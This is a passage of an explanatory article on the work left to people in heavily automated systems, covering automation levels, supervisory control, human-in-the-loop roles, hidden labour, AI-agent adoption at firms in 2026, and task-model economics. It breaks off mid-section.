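# Human roles and understanding in largely automated systems

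## Automation and the people who remain in it

When an organisation automates most of a process, some people usually stay in it. They watch the machines, repair them, approve their proposals, take over when something goes wrong, or sign for the result. Researchers have studied these people since the Second World War, first in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, and more recently in offices where AI systems do the routine work.

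The insurer Allianz has one of these offices in Australia. Storms cut the power and refrigerated food spoils, so many small claims arrive just when staff are busy with damaged houses. In July 2025 the company launched Project Nemo, which uses seven AI agents to handle food claims of up to 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes the steps. A planner agent starts the claim and a cyber agent looks after data security. A coverage agent checks the policy, a weather agent looks for a matching storm, a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the sum. An audit agent then summarises the results for a claims employee, who decides whether to pay. The process takes less than five minutes from the customer's filing to the employee's review.

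The employee's task is to read a summary, then approve or refuse a payment. They may know exactly what a sound summary looks like without knowing how the weather agent matches a suburb to a storm, or what a month of approvals adds up to for customers and the company. Someone who assessed claims by hand before 2025 may still be able to settle one from the policy wording alone, a skill that a recruit who has only ever read summaries may lack. Allianz places "ultimate responsibility" with a claims professional, who will have to explain a bad payment but may not have had the means to prevent it.

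These four questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ. An employee can keep all of an assessor's skill without using it, or be responsible for a payment without understanding it.

### Automation, systems, operators and agents

Automation is a machine doing, fully or in part, something a person did or could do. This definition follows a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, a standard reference in human factors, the study of how people and equipment fit together. Elish (2019) points out in *Moral Crumple Zones* that their definition makes automation a matter of degree. Other definitions are narrower. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, requires that the machine perform the function independently and that a human formerly performed it. On a strict reading, Nemo's weather check would count only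 if clerks used to look up the weather, and a payout proposal that waits for a person's approval might not count at all. The broader definition includes both.

Much office work consists of passing cases along. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines process automation as giving a machine at least one task, or at least one link between two tasks. The planner agent automates a link, since it starts a sequence that a team leader might once have started but doesn't assess anything itself.

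A sociotechnical system consists of the people, machines, rules and organisations that together produce a result. For a food claim, these include the seven agents, the employee, the policy wording, the 500-dollar limit, the staff training and the managers who compare the agents' outputs with what happened to the claims. The wider term matters because talk of "agents" draws attention to the software alone. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agent systems, warns that such vocabulary can make software sound human and obscure the sociotechnical system around it.

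The operator is the person who works closest to the automated process and can act on it while it runs. In the claims office, that is the employee who approves payments. The customer who filed the claim, a manager who reads a dashboard afterwards and the developer who wrote the payout rules are not operators. The roles are harder to separate when one person holds several of them. A programmer who sets an AI agent to work on their own code is both its customer and its operator, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as a blurring of user and overseer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses "operator" differently, to mean a user who stays in charge of the planning while the agent helps on request. That is nearly the reverse of the claims employee's position.

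An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little direction on each step. It uses tools, which are software functions it can call, such as a database query or a web search. A basic chatbot, by contrast, returns a single output to a single query. The field has not settled on a definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that even the leading AI companies stress different properties. OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own process and tool use.

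*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), a paper on jobs, sets a stricter test for an agent: it must receive a goal instead of a task, choose and use its own tools, keep track of its progress between steps, and deliver finished work without human intervention. Nemo's weather agent probably doesn't qualify, because it makes only one narrow check. The seven agents together come closer, since nobody intervenes between the customer's filing and the audit agent's summary, although the order of the steps looks largely fixed in advance.

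### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens included it in their 2000 paper. The table gives the levels in simplified wording and describes how the claims office would work at each one.

| Level | What the machine does | In a claims office |
|---|---|---|
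| 1 | Offers no help | A clerk reads the claim and the policy, decides, and pays |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows "pay", "pay in part", "refuse" and "ask for evidence" |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the two that fit the policy |
| 4 | Recommends one | The screen shows "pay 250 dollars"; the clerk makes the payment |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | The clerk clicks "approve" and the software pays |
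| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The software pays after an hour unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The software pays and sends the clerk a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The clerk can look the payment up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software reports only the payments it selects |
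| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The software pays, and no clerk has any part in it |

The seemingly small step from level 5 to level 6 changes a great deal, because an employee who does nothing blocks the payment at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

Nemo's payment decision is at level 5 if the employee's approval itself releases the money, and at level 4 if the employee must then make the payment separately. Allianz automates some of its other claims further. Its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of German pet insurance claims in 2025 were processed fully automatically, which puts those claims at level 7 or higher, while cases in which the system is uncertain go to human experts. The same report stresses that potential rejections in the Australian office go to experienced claims handlers. According to Allianz, a person makes every payment decision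 in Nemo. If people instead saw only the potential rejections and the software paid all other claims by itself, the office would run at two levels at once, level 5 for refusals and level 7 or higher for payments.

A single number also doesn't show which part of a task is automated, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. The ten levels mainly describe deciding, and low and high automation take different forms in the other stages.

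In the claims office, agents do nearly all the gathering (they consult the policy and the weather record) and nearly all the analysis (they match the storm to the claim and look for fraud). At the deciding stage, the payout agent proposes a sum and the employee accepts or refuses it. At the acting stage, software may well move the money once the employee approves. The employee therefore keeps the decision, but machines supply almost everything it is based on, including the summary. To decide independently, the employee would have to redo some of the gathering, and a level-5 label doesn't indicate whether the office allows time for that.

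*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the influence of the undersea scale on the levels of driving automation that regulators and car makers use, and then on scales for AI agents. For agents, it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency switch.

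The claims employee is closest to an approver, but the fit is imperfect. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and in the claims office that is a customer the employee may never speak to.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user, so a simple agent can have more autonomy than a very capable one. Allianz could move its seven agents from level 5 to level 7 by removing the approval step, without improving the agents. Someone still chooses the level, though an agent's capability may influence that choice.

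### Supervisory control

Levels of automation describe the machine's share of the work, while the person's share is usually called supervisory control. The concept owes most to Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run under automatic control.

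They give the term a strict sense and a looser one. In the strict sense, the computer must close a control loop by measuring the process through sensors, acting on it, and measuring again, as a thermostat does with room temperature. The person sets the starting conditions, receives reports and occasionally adjusts something. In the looser sense, a computer only has to stand between the person and the process, turning raw data into a display and general commands into detailed actions. A nuclear power plant fits the strict sense. The claims office fits at most the looser one, because its agents finish one case and begin the next instead of holding anything steady.

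In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020), Sheridan compares the supervisor to a boss with human subordinates. The supervisor gives goals and constraints, and the machine works out the movements. He describes six stages of development, from a person doing the task by hand, through displays and computer aids, to one person supervising several processes at once. In *Automation*, a short undated paper, he says the supervisor has to plan the work, program the machine, monitor it, diagnose problems, intervene if necessary, and learn from experience.

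In the claims office, the employee who approves payments has only some of the roles on the list. Managers and developers did the planning and programming before the first claim arrived, and managers with dashboards do much of the learning. The employee does some monitoring and some diagnosis when a summary looks odd, and can intervene only by refusing to approve a payment. The comparison with a boss hides these limits, because a boss usually sets the goals, can change the instructions, and has contact with the staff beyond a summary written by one of them.

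### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses fewer terms. A human in the loop is a person whose decision or approval the system needs before it acts. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without any human input. Roughly, a person is in the loop at level 5 and below, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop at level 10. Levels 7 to 9 count as on or out of the loop depending on whether the person learns of an action in time to stop or undo any of it.

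Arguments about weapons did much to spread the three phrases. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robots by whether they could select targets and deliver force only on a human command, under human oversight, or with no human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) still cites it for the first category. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, explains that American military policy has its own terms. The policy calls a weapon with a human on the loop a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and uses "autonomous weapon system" for both supervised and unsupervised weapons.

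Other sources use these terms loosely. Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to three separate traditions, in aviation, weapons and machine learning. In machine learning it can mean only that people label data. Allianz applies it to staff who monitor an AI system and can correct it, although such staff are on the loop. Human factors researchers also call operators "out of the loop" when they have lost track of what the machine is doing, even if they are formally in the loop because every action still needs their approval.

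A person can also be in the loop for one step of a process and out of it for another. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of an air-to-air missile. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set region, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates the interception. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. Likewise, the claims employee is in the loop for the payment but not for the fraud check, so the statement that the office "has a human in the loop" is true but leaves out which steps involve the human.

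### Where the literature comes from

Sheridan traces the oldest work on these questions to the Second World War, when engineers were building cockpits and gunsights that their users could not read or reach. Between about 1955 and 1970, researchers modelled the human operator with the same mathematics as the machine. After 1970, computers shifted researchers' attention from operators' hands and eyes to their thinking. The aviation industry took the subject seriously early, and the nuclear industry did so after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Bainbridge (1983), the best-known paper on the work that automation leaves to people, drew on process plants and flight decks. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) extends this history to adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during operation.

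Economists divide occupations into tasks and ask which of these a machine can do, and at what cost. Philosophers and lawyers ask when it is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine did. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Since about 2023, a fast-growing body of work has dealt with generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and with agents built on it.

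These literatures share a vocabulary but don't fit together neatly. Vu and colleagues reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and observed that research on human-automation interaction mostly concerns sensing and moving, often in an emergency. They leave open how far lessons from plane crashes and reactor accidents apply to office work. A pilot may have seconds to take over, while the claims employee can put off a doubtful summary until later in the day. If the employee approves a bad one, nobody may notice for weeks.

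## The tasks left to people

A residual task is work left to people after an organisation has automated the rest of a process. Some residual tasks are older than the automation, such as settling a disputed claim. Others exist only because of it, such as reading an audit agent's summary, which nobody had to do when clerks assessed spoiled food by hand. The word "residual" can mislead because it suggests the old job with some pieces missing. Researchers in cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that dates from the early 1980s, hold that new automation changes the kind of work people do, and that some of the new work is unlike anything they did before. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, considers this the field's central idea.

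Tasks end up with people in three ways. Designers fail to automate some tasks, and they assign others to people because people do them better. People also keep some tasks that a machine could do just as well, because customers, courts, unions or the public want a person there.

### What the designer could not automate

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them from the system. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, identified two ironies in this attitude. The first is that designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of operating problems. The second is that a designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves them the tasks the designer can't work out how to automate. Because these tasks weren't chosen to suit a person or to fit together, the operator gets "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little support for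 doing them.

In a process plant, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and, if it fails, either call someone more experienced or take over. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may perform like a beginner. The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too, and they also lack a current picture of it. In manually run plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for this. Something is usually wrong with the process when the operator has to step in, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, and are likely to have neither.

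Monitoring is also difficult for people. Experiments on vigilance had shown that they can't watch for rare events for much more than half an hour, so the plant needs automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is to asking operators to monitor a computer's decisions. If engineers can specify the rules completely, the computer will apply them faster and more precisely than a person can, and to more variables at once, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following them. The operator can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for these decisions,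 the operator has no sound basis for accepting one and rejecting another. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

This conclusion depends on the assumption that checking an answer takes the same ability as producing it, which is often false. Someone who could never work out the shortest route through forty delivery stops can still see that a proposed route leaves one out. The claims employee at Allianz may have no idea how to match a suburb to a storm, but will notice a television on a list of spoiled food. People sometimes know things that the machine has no record of. The argument is also about checking in real time. Bainbridge grants that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers", and claims employees, unlike pilots, can usually take their time. The task is impossible when the person has the same information as the machine,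 less time to use it, and no test easier than making the decision. Checking a fraud score computed from thousands of past claims nearly meets these conditions.

Bainbridge's remedy is to have the computer make decisions by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow. An operator who disagrees with a decision can then trace it back to the step where the disagreement starts. Bainbridge admits that this may not be the most efficient method technically, so the company might have to give up some of the performance it bought the computer for.

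### Giving each side what it does best

In an older approach, the designer deliberately gives each task to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control for the US National Research Council, and engineers still call its comparison of people and machines the Fitts list. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and with precise force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, computing, and doing many things at once. The approach has a mocking nickname, MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

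The list at least takes account of what people are good at. But Bainbridge, drawing on other researchers of the time, judged it "no longer sufficient" because it treats tasks as separable. When automation takes the easy parts of a job, the difficult parts can become harder, because the operator learned what was normal from the easy parts. A claims employee who sees only strange claims may lose the sense of what makes a claim strange. The list also does nothing to maintain the operator's skill or motivation. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

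A human strength can be undesirable in a machine. Lists comparing people with machines credit people with "graceful degradation", meaning that their performance declines gradually under strain instead of collapsing. Bainbridge argues that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a machine that compensates for a growing fault hides the fault until nobody can control it.

The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price take up this criticism in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They cite the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who argued that automation creates new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones, rather than simply replacing a human weakness. A person who no longer has to do calculations, for example, may have to stay alert for hours, which people do badly.

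The list is also dated. Perceiving patterns and improvising were human strengths in 1951, but software now does much of both. A company that divides work by comparing abilities has to repeat the comparison whenever it gets a better AI model. Economists' models of task allocation include costs as well as abilities, so a person in these models may keep a task that a machine does better.

### People kept for other reasons

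Bainbridge expected people to stay in automated systems partly because "criteria other than efficiency are involved". Automating a rare mode of operation may cost more than the product is worth, or the public may not accept a dangerous plant with nobody in it. Crootof and colleagues extend this idea to law and policy, observing that policymakers who demand a human in the loop rarely specify what that person should do, which makes it impossible to tell whether the requirement has worked. They distinguish nine roles, and one person can fill several of them.

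| Role | What the person is there for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To catch errors, allow for unusual circumstances, or counter bias | A physician adjusts a risk estimate for a patient who refuses blood transfusions |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes control when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for a decision | A judge explains the length of a prison sentence |
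| Dignitary | To treat the person affected as a person | An official hears someone out before a decision that will change their life |
| Accountability | To answer for the result | A physician has the final say over what the software recommends |
| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about the risks | A reviewer's presence satisfies a rule, whatever the reviewer does |
| Friction | To slow the system down | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade |
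| Warm body | To keep a job | A driver stays in an automated truck |
| Interface | To connect the system with its users | A tax adviser enters a client's data and explains the result |

Each role requires something different. To correct errors, a person must be able to change the result. To give honest reasons for a decision, they must understand how the machine reached it, but they don't need to be able to change it. To absorb liability, they may only need to be present.

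Crootof and colleagues illustrate the corrective role with MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked, and started taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't reply. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The reviewers probably caught many errors, although their cases may have differed from the rest to begin with. To settle a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination. On these figures, human review would have reduced the harm but left a great deal of it.

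Some evidence supports having people give the reasons for decisions. In an experiment that Crootof and colleagues cite, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found that people regard a decision as less legitimate the more AI is involved in it. But a person who doesn't know the basis for the machine's output can only rationalise the decision, which may then seem more legitimate without being any better.

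The strong version of the argument from dignity holds that a decision is more humane simply because a human took part. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the person protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering an individual's circumstances or giving them a chance to object. Under this version, protecting dignity is not a separate task, and an official who approves every file without reading it does not protect anyone's dignity.

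Unlike the other roles, the "warm body" role benefits the worker in the loop. It may even harm the people whom the system's decisions affect, for example if doctors who keep their place in a diagnosis make it less accurate. Professionals who want to protect their jobs usually argue that they catch errors. Crootof and colleagues want the two reasons kept apart, because better software could also reduce errors but would not protect jobs. The Social Science Research Council, a research organisation in New York, describes a wave of bills in American state legislatures in 2026 that require a person in the loop in particular sectors, and reports that unions see them as vital protection against job losses.

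Liability can also keep people in automated systems. As long as the law assigns liability to whoever was involved when the harm occurred, developers have a reason to involve someone, even a person with no real power to change the decision.

The claims employee at Allianz plainly fills the accountability role and probably the corrective one, and may also have to explain refusals. How the company should judge the arrangement depends on which role matters most. If the employee is there to correct errors, Allianz should count the bad payments they stop. Stopping none would not be a reason against having an employee whose main role is to answer for the payments.

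### Kinds of residual work

Most of the work left to people is of six kinds: setting goals, handling exceptions, verification, maintenance, dealing with the public, and signing. The reason for keeping a person doesn't determine what work they do each day.

Setting goals means deciding what the system should achieve and within what limits, such as Allianz's 500-dollar ceiling. This task can grow as other work disappears. A product design team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to write short texts such as the greetings on Claude's website. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the team began leaving this writing to AI in spring 2026 and moved on to writing instructions and tests for the model.

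Exceptions are cases that the automated process can't or shouldn't complete, such as a claim with a missing document or an aircraft with a failed sensor. People who handle only exceptions have a harder mix of cases than those who once handled everything. Verification is checking whether a machine's output is right before relying on it, as an employee does with a payment. It differs from monitoring, which is following a process while it runs, such as when a plant operator watches a temperature.

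Maintenance covers repairing, adjusting and improving the system. Even electric power networks, which were already highly automated, needed people for all three tasks, according to a 1975 paper by Bibby and colleagues that Bainbridge quotes. Dealing with the public includes the interface role in the table. Some of this work is skilled, such as a physician turning a patient's vague complaint into terms that software can use, but a clerk at a licensing office may only be able to tell people what the computer allows.

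Signing means formally taking responsibility for a result. People often verify and sign with the same click, but these are separate tasks. A junior accountant may check the figures that a partner signs, and a hurried manager may sign something nobody has checked. If an office doubles the number of cases per employee, each case still gets a signature, but employees have less time to check it.

### Hidden labour

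Some of the work left to people is invisible to those who use the system. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, an anthropologist and a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, studied workers on online task platforms in the United States and India, and called this work "ghost work" in their 2019 book of that name. In one of their examples, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard, so his security selfie no longer matches the photograph on file. The software sends both pictures to a worker in India, who has moments to decide whether they show the same man. The driver and the waiting passenger never learn that anyone else was involved.

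Platform workers also label training data and remove violent images. Gray and Suri argue that such work will persist as automation advances. As machines learn one task, companies attempt more ambitious ones, which produce new cases that only people can resolve.

Driverless taxis currently use people to help with exceptions. When a car can't interpret something, such as a police officer waving traffic around a fire hose, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who looks through its cameras and replies. The passenger may never notice this exchange. The assistant normally gives advice while the car keeps control of the steering and brakes, unlike in remote driving.

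Staffing figures vary with what companies count. Waymo, the largest American operator, told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks, so 70 on duty implies close to 300 assistants in total. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise, a rival that has since closed its taxi service, had about 1.5 workers for each vehicle. That figure covered operations staff generally, so it can't be used to measure how much the need for remote assistance has fallen. The Waymo figure excludes everyone who cleans, charges, repairs and retrieves the cars.

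### Inside an AI company in 2026

Office workers who direct AI agents are in a position somewhat like that of the remote assistants, but they also set the goals. The most detailed figures on them come from Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published in October. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report, the study combined employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars, hiring scorecards and 17 in-depth interviews.

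By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the researchers counted the running time of sessions that an employee directed, left out any wait of more than 30 minutes, and divided by the hours that staff would work in a 40-hour week. This excludes agents that run entirely by themselves, so the ratio understates total agent work. But employees may well work more than 40 hours, and the shorter waits apparently do count, so some of the six hours may be idle time.

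Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. But the figure measures clock time, so an agent that finishes while its user is in a meeting counts as waiting even if nobody needed the result sooner. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost almost nothing, unlike an idle factory machine, which ties up money.

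The estimates of reading time are stronger evidence of a bottleneck. The researchers calculated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents produce in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
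| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At that speed, 424 hours of reading comes to more than six million words. A week has only 168 hours, so no engineer could read it all. Much of this may be intermediate text that nobody needs to see, but verification in these departments still has to rely on samples, automated tests, summaries or other agents. Someone then has to judge whether those are reliable, which is the same question Bainbridge raised about alarms.

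Employees have responded with "meta-work", the study's term for tasks such as building tools to track agents and monitoring the sequences in which they run. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Hochstein's examples include writing specifications for groups of agents, reviewing agents' performance, and having one agent check another's output. Another is building an agent to sort the requests of all the others, which is necessary because agents are poor at signalling urgency. One engineer complained that they make trivial requests with as much alarm as if there were an emergency.

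Engineers submit about five times as many code changes as they did six months earlier. According to the Korean summary, the researchers found that 192 engineers who had adopted agents added much more code than 74 who had not. Colleagues deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. This is only partly reassuring, because people have to notice a fault before they can reverse the code, and those who can't read most of it may notice fewer faults. The researchers caution that adoption wasn't random and that more code isn't necessarily better.

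Hiring has changed too. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of technical staff from 21% to 14%. The figures come from a company that tripled in size within a year and still hired more technical people overall, so a different mix of vacancies could explain part of the fall. An internal survey from April 2026, quoted in Token Runner, suggests that AI explains some of it. Roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams, and one in five managers of software engineers, said AI had led them to cut back on hiring. Managers now look more for judgement and the ability to work independently. Agents increasingly do the well-defined tasks that juniors used to do and learn from.

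Anthropic is an unusual company because its staff have early access to the best models and, in one employee's words, feel "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything. They may therefore give agents work that another firm would leave undone. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it benefits if people believe that its agents are tireless and that only human slowness holds them back. The hiring results are harder to dismiss as advertising, and the researchers concede that none of the company's measures to protect its staff addresses the decline in junior hires.

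### Other workplaces in 2026

For *Working with AI* (November 2026), Anthropic's economists then conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which matches the pattern at Anthropic, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it. That would be a reason to expect new tasks for people, as well as those left over from their old work. But the sample included only companies that use Claude, and firms that had tried such tools and given up would have reported different experiences.

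According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both can be true because the first claim is about the amount of code and the second is about the number of changes. A programmer who writes one sentence of instruction and corrects two lines out of five hundred has written almost none of the change, but without them the change might not have happened or might have been wrong.

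Outside the AI companies, the best-known figures concern "botsitting", a word Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) use in *The Work AI Index 2026* for the labour of making AI usable. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer, half in the United States and the others in Britain and Australia. Respondents averaged 6.4 hours a week on botsitting: 2.3 hours giving AI tools background information, 2.2 hours supervising their output, 1.7 hours fixing problems, and the rest on tasks such as cleaning up and switching between tools. Botsitting took 37% of their time with AI, slightly more than the 36% they spent using it to produce work.

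The same workers estimated that automation saved them about 11 hours a week. Subtracting 6.4 from 11 wouldn't give a reliable net saving, because all these figures are recollections and some people may have already allowed for botsitting. Some botsitting is also useful. Hinds and colleagues regard most of it as drudgery, but their definition includes checking important results and supplying knowledge that the software couldn't have. Workers who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who reported little gain.

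Glean, which sells a workplace AI platform, published the survey. One of the survey's main conclusions, that AI works better when it has access to an organisation's context, is close to a sales argument. The sample also leans towards senior staff and the technology sector. But respondents admitted to some things they had good reason to hide. Forty-one per cent said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked, and 12% said they had knowingly passed on output they believed was wrong.

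## How economists explain which tasks people keep

Economists explain who does what by comparing costs. In the task model, the standard framework in labour economics, making a product requires a set of tasks, and a firm gives each one to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. The simplest version of the model treats each task as independent of the others. More recent models include the ways tasks depend on each other, which leads to different predictions about what work people will do.

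### The task model

The idea goes back to the economist Joseph Zeira, who in 1998 described growth as a series of innovations that move work from labour to capital. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) credit David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane with first using the framework systematically to study inequality, in 2003. Autor, Levy and Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, whether clerical or manual, because programmers can write these down as step-by-step instructions. They thought computers would make people more productive at non-routine problem-solving and complex communication. That boundary has since moved. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Automation* that AI systems trained on huge collections of human work now rival people at a growing range of demanding cognitive tasks.

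The principle behind the model has held up better than the list of routine tasks. People keep the tasks in which they have a comparative advantage, meaning those they do best relative to the machine, even if the machine is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 standard claims or settle 4 disputed ones, while a clerk can process 5 or settle 2. The machine is twenty times as fast at standard claims but only twice as fast at disputes, so the clerk's comparative advantage is in disputes. If the machine costs 100 dollars an hour and the clerk costs 30, a dispute costs 25 dollars to settle by machine and 15 by clerk. A standard claim costs 1 dollar by machine and 6 by clerk, so the clerk keeps only the disputes.

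If machine time then falls to 50 dollars an hour, the machine can settle a dispute for 12.50 dollars. The clerk can keep the work only by accepting less than 25 dollars an hour. Comparative advantage explains which tasks people keep, but it doesn't set a lower limit on their pay.

Technology can also create tasks, a possibility Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo added to the model in 2018. In their framework, automation always reduces labour's share of national income, while new tasks for people tend to raise it. Acemoglu and colleagues tested both effects on 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the United States. Between 1980 and 2016, if a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours per person fell by 8.2%. If a group gained 10% more tasks, its relative wages rose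 by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. Together, lost and new tasks account for 67% to 84% of the changes in wages between groups.

These estimates show that people whose tasks were automated fell behind others, but not whether they became poorer in absolute terms, since automation can also lower production costs and so raise wages generally. The data also end before generative AI, so they can't show how many new tasks it will create, though directing and monitoring agents at Anthropic is an obvious candidate.

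### Adding up tasks

In its simplest form, the model assumes that tasks are separable, meaning that how well or how cheaply someone does one task doesn't depend on who does the others. Under the rule in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026), the firm gives each task to the candidate with the lowest risk-adjusted cost, without considering neighbouring tasks. An AI agent with low running costs can still be more expensive than a person once the firm counts unreliability, compliance problems and damage to its reputation.

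Separability also makes it easy to build an exposure index, which measures the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economics newsletter aleximas, describes how people wrongly take "80% exposed" to mean that 80% of a job will disappear. That would be a reasonable guess if the job's tasks were unrelated, but one task done badly can ruin the result of the others, as when a cook gets one step of a recipe wrong and spoils the dish.

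Separability can also fail because firms know too little about their staff. Valenzuela-Stookey (2025), in *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information*, models a firm whose workers know which tasks they prefer, while the firm does not. If this hidden information matters little, automating one task lowers the cost of having people do the others. If it matters a lot, tasks can become complements, and automating one can raise that cost. A firm may therefore have to decide jointly whether to automate two tasks, even if they are technically unrelated.

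### When qualities multiply

The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production (1993) is named after the faulty rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In this theory, if every step has to go well for a product to be worth anything, the qualities of the steps multiply, and one bad step ruins the good ones. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to machines and adds that a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest.

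In this model, the quality of a manual task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it, and output is the product of all the qualities. If a job has three equally important tasks and the worker divides the day evenly among them, each task has a quality of 1/3, so output is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or about 0.037. If a machine does one task at quality q, the worker spends half the day on each of the other two, and output becomes q × 1/2 × 1/2 = q/4. This is larger than 1/27 whenever q is above 4/27, or about 0.148.

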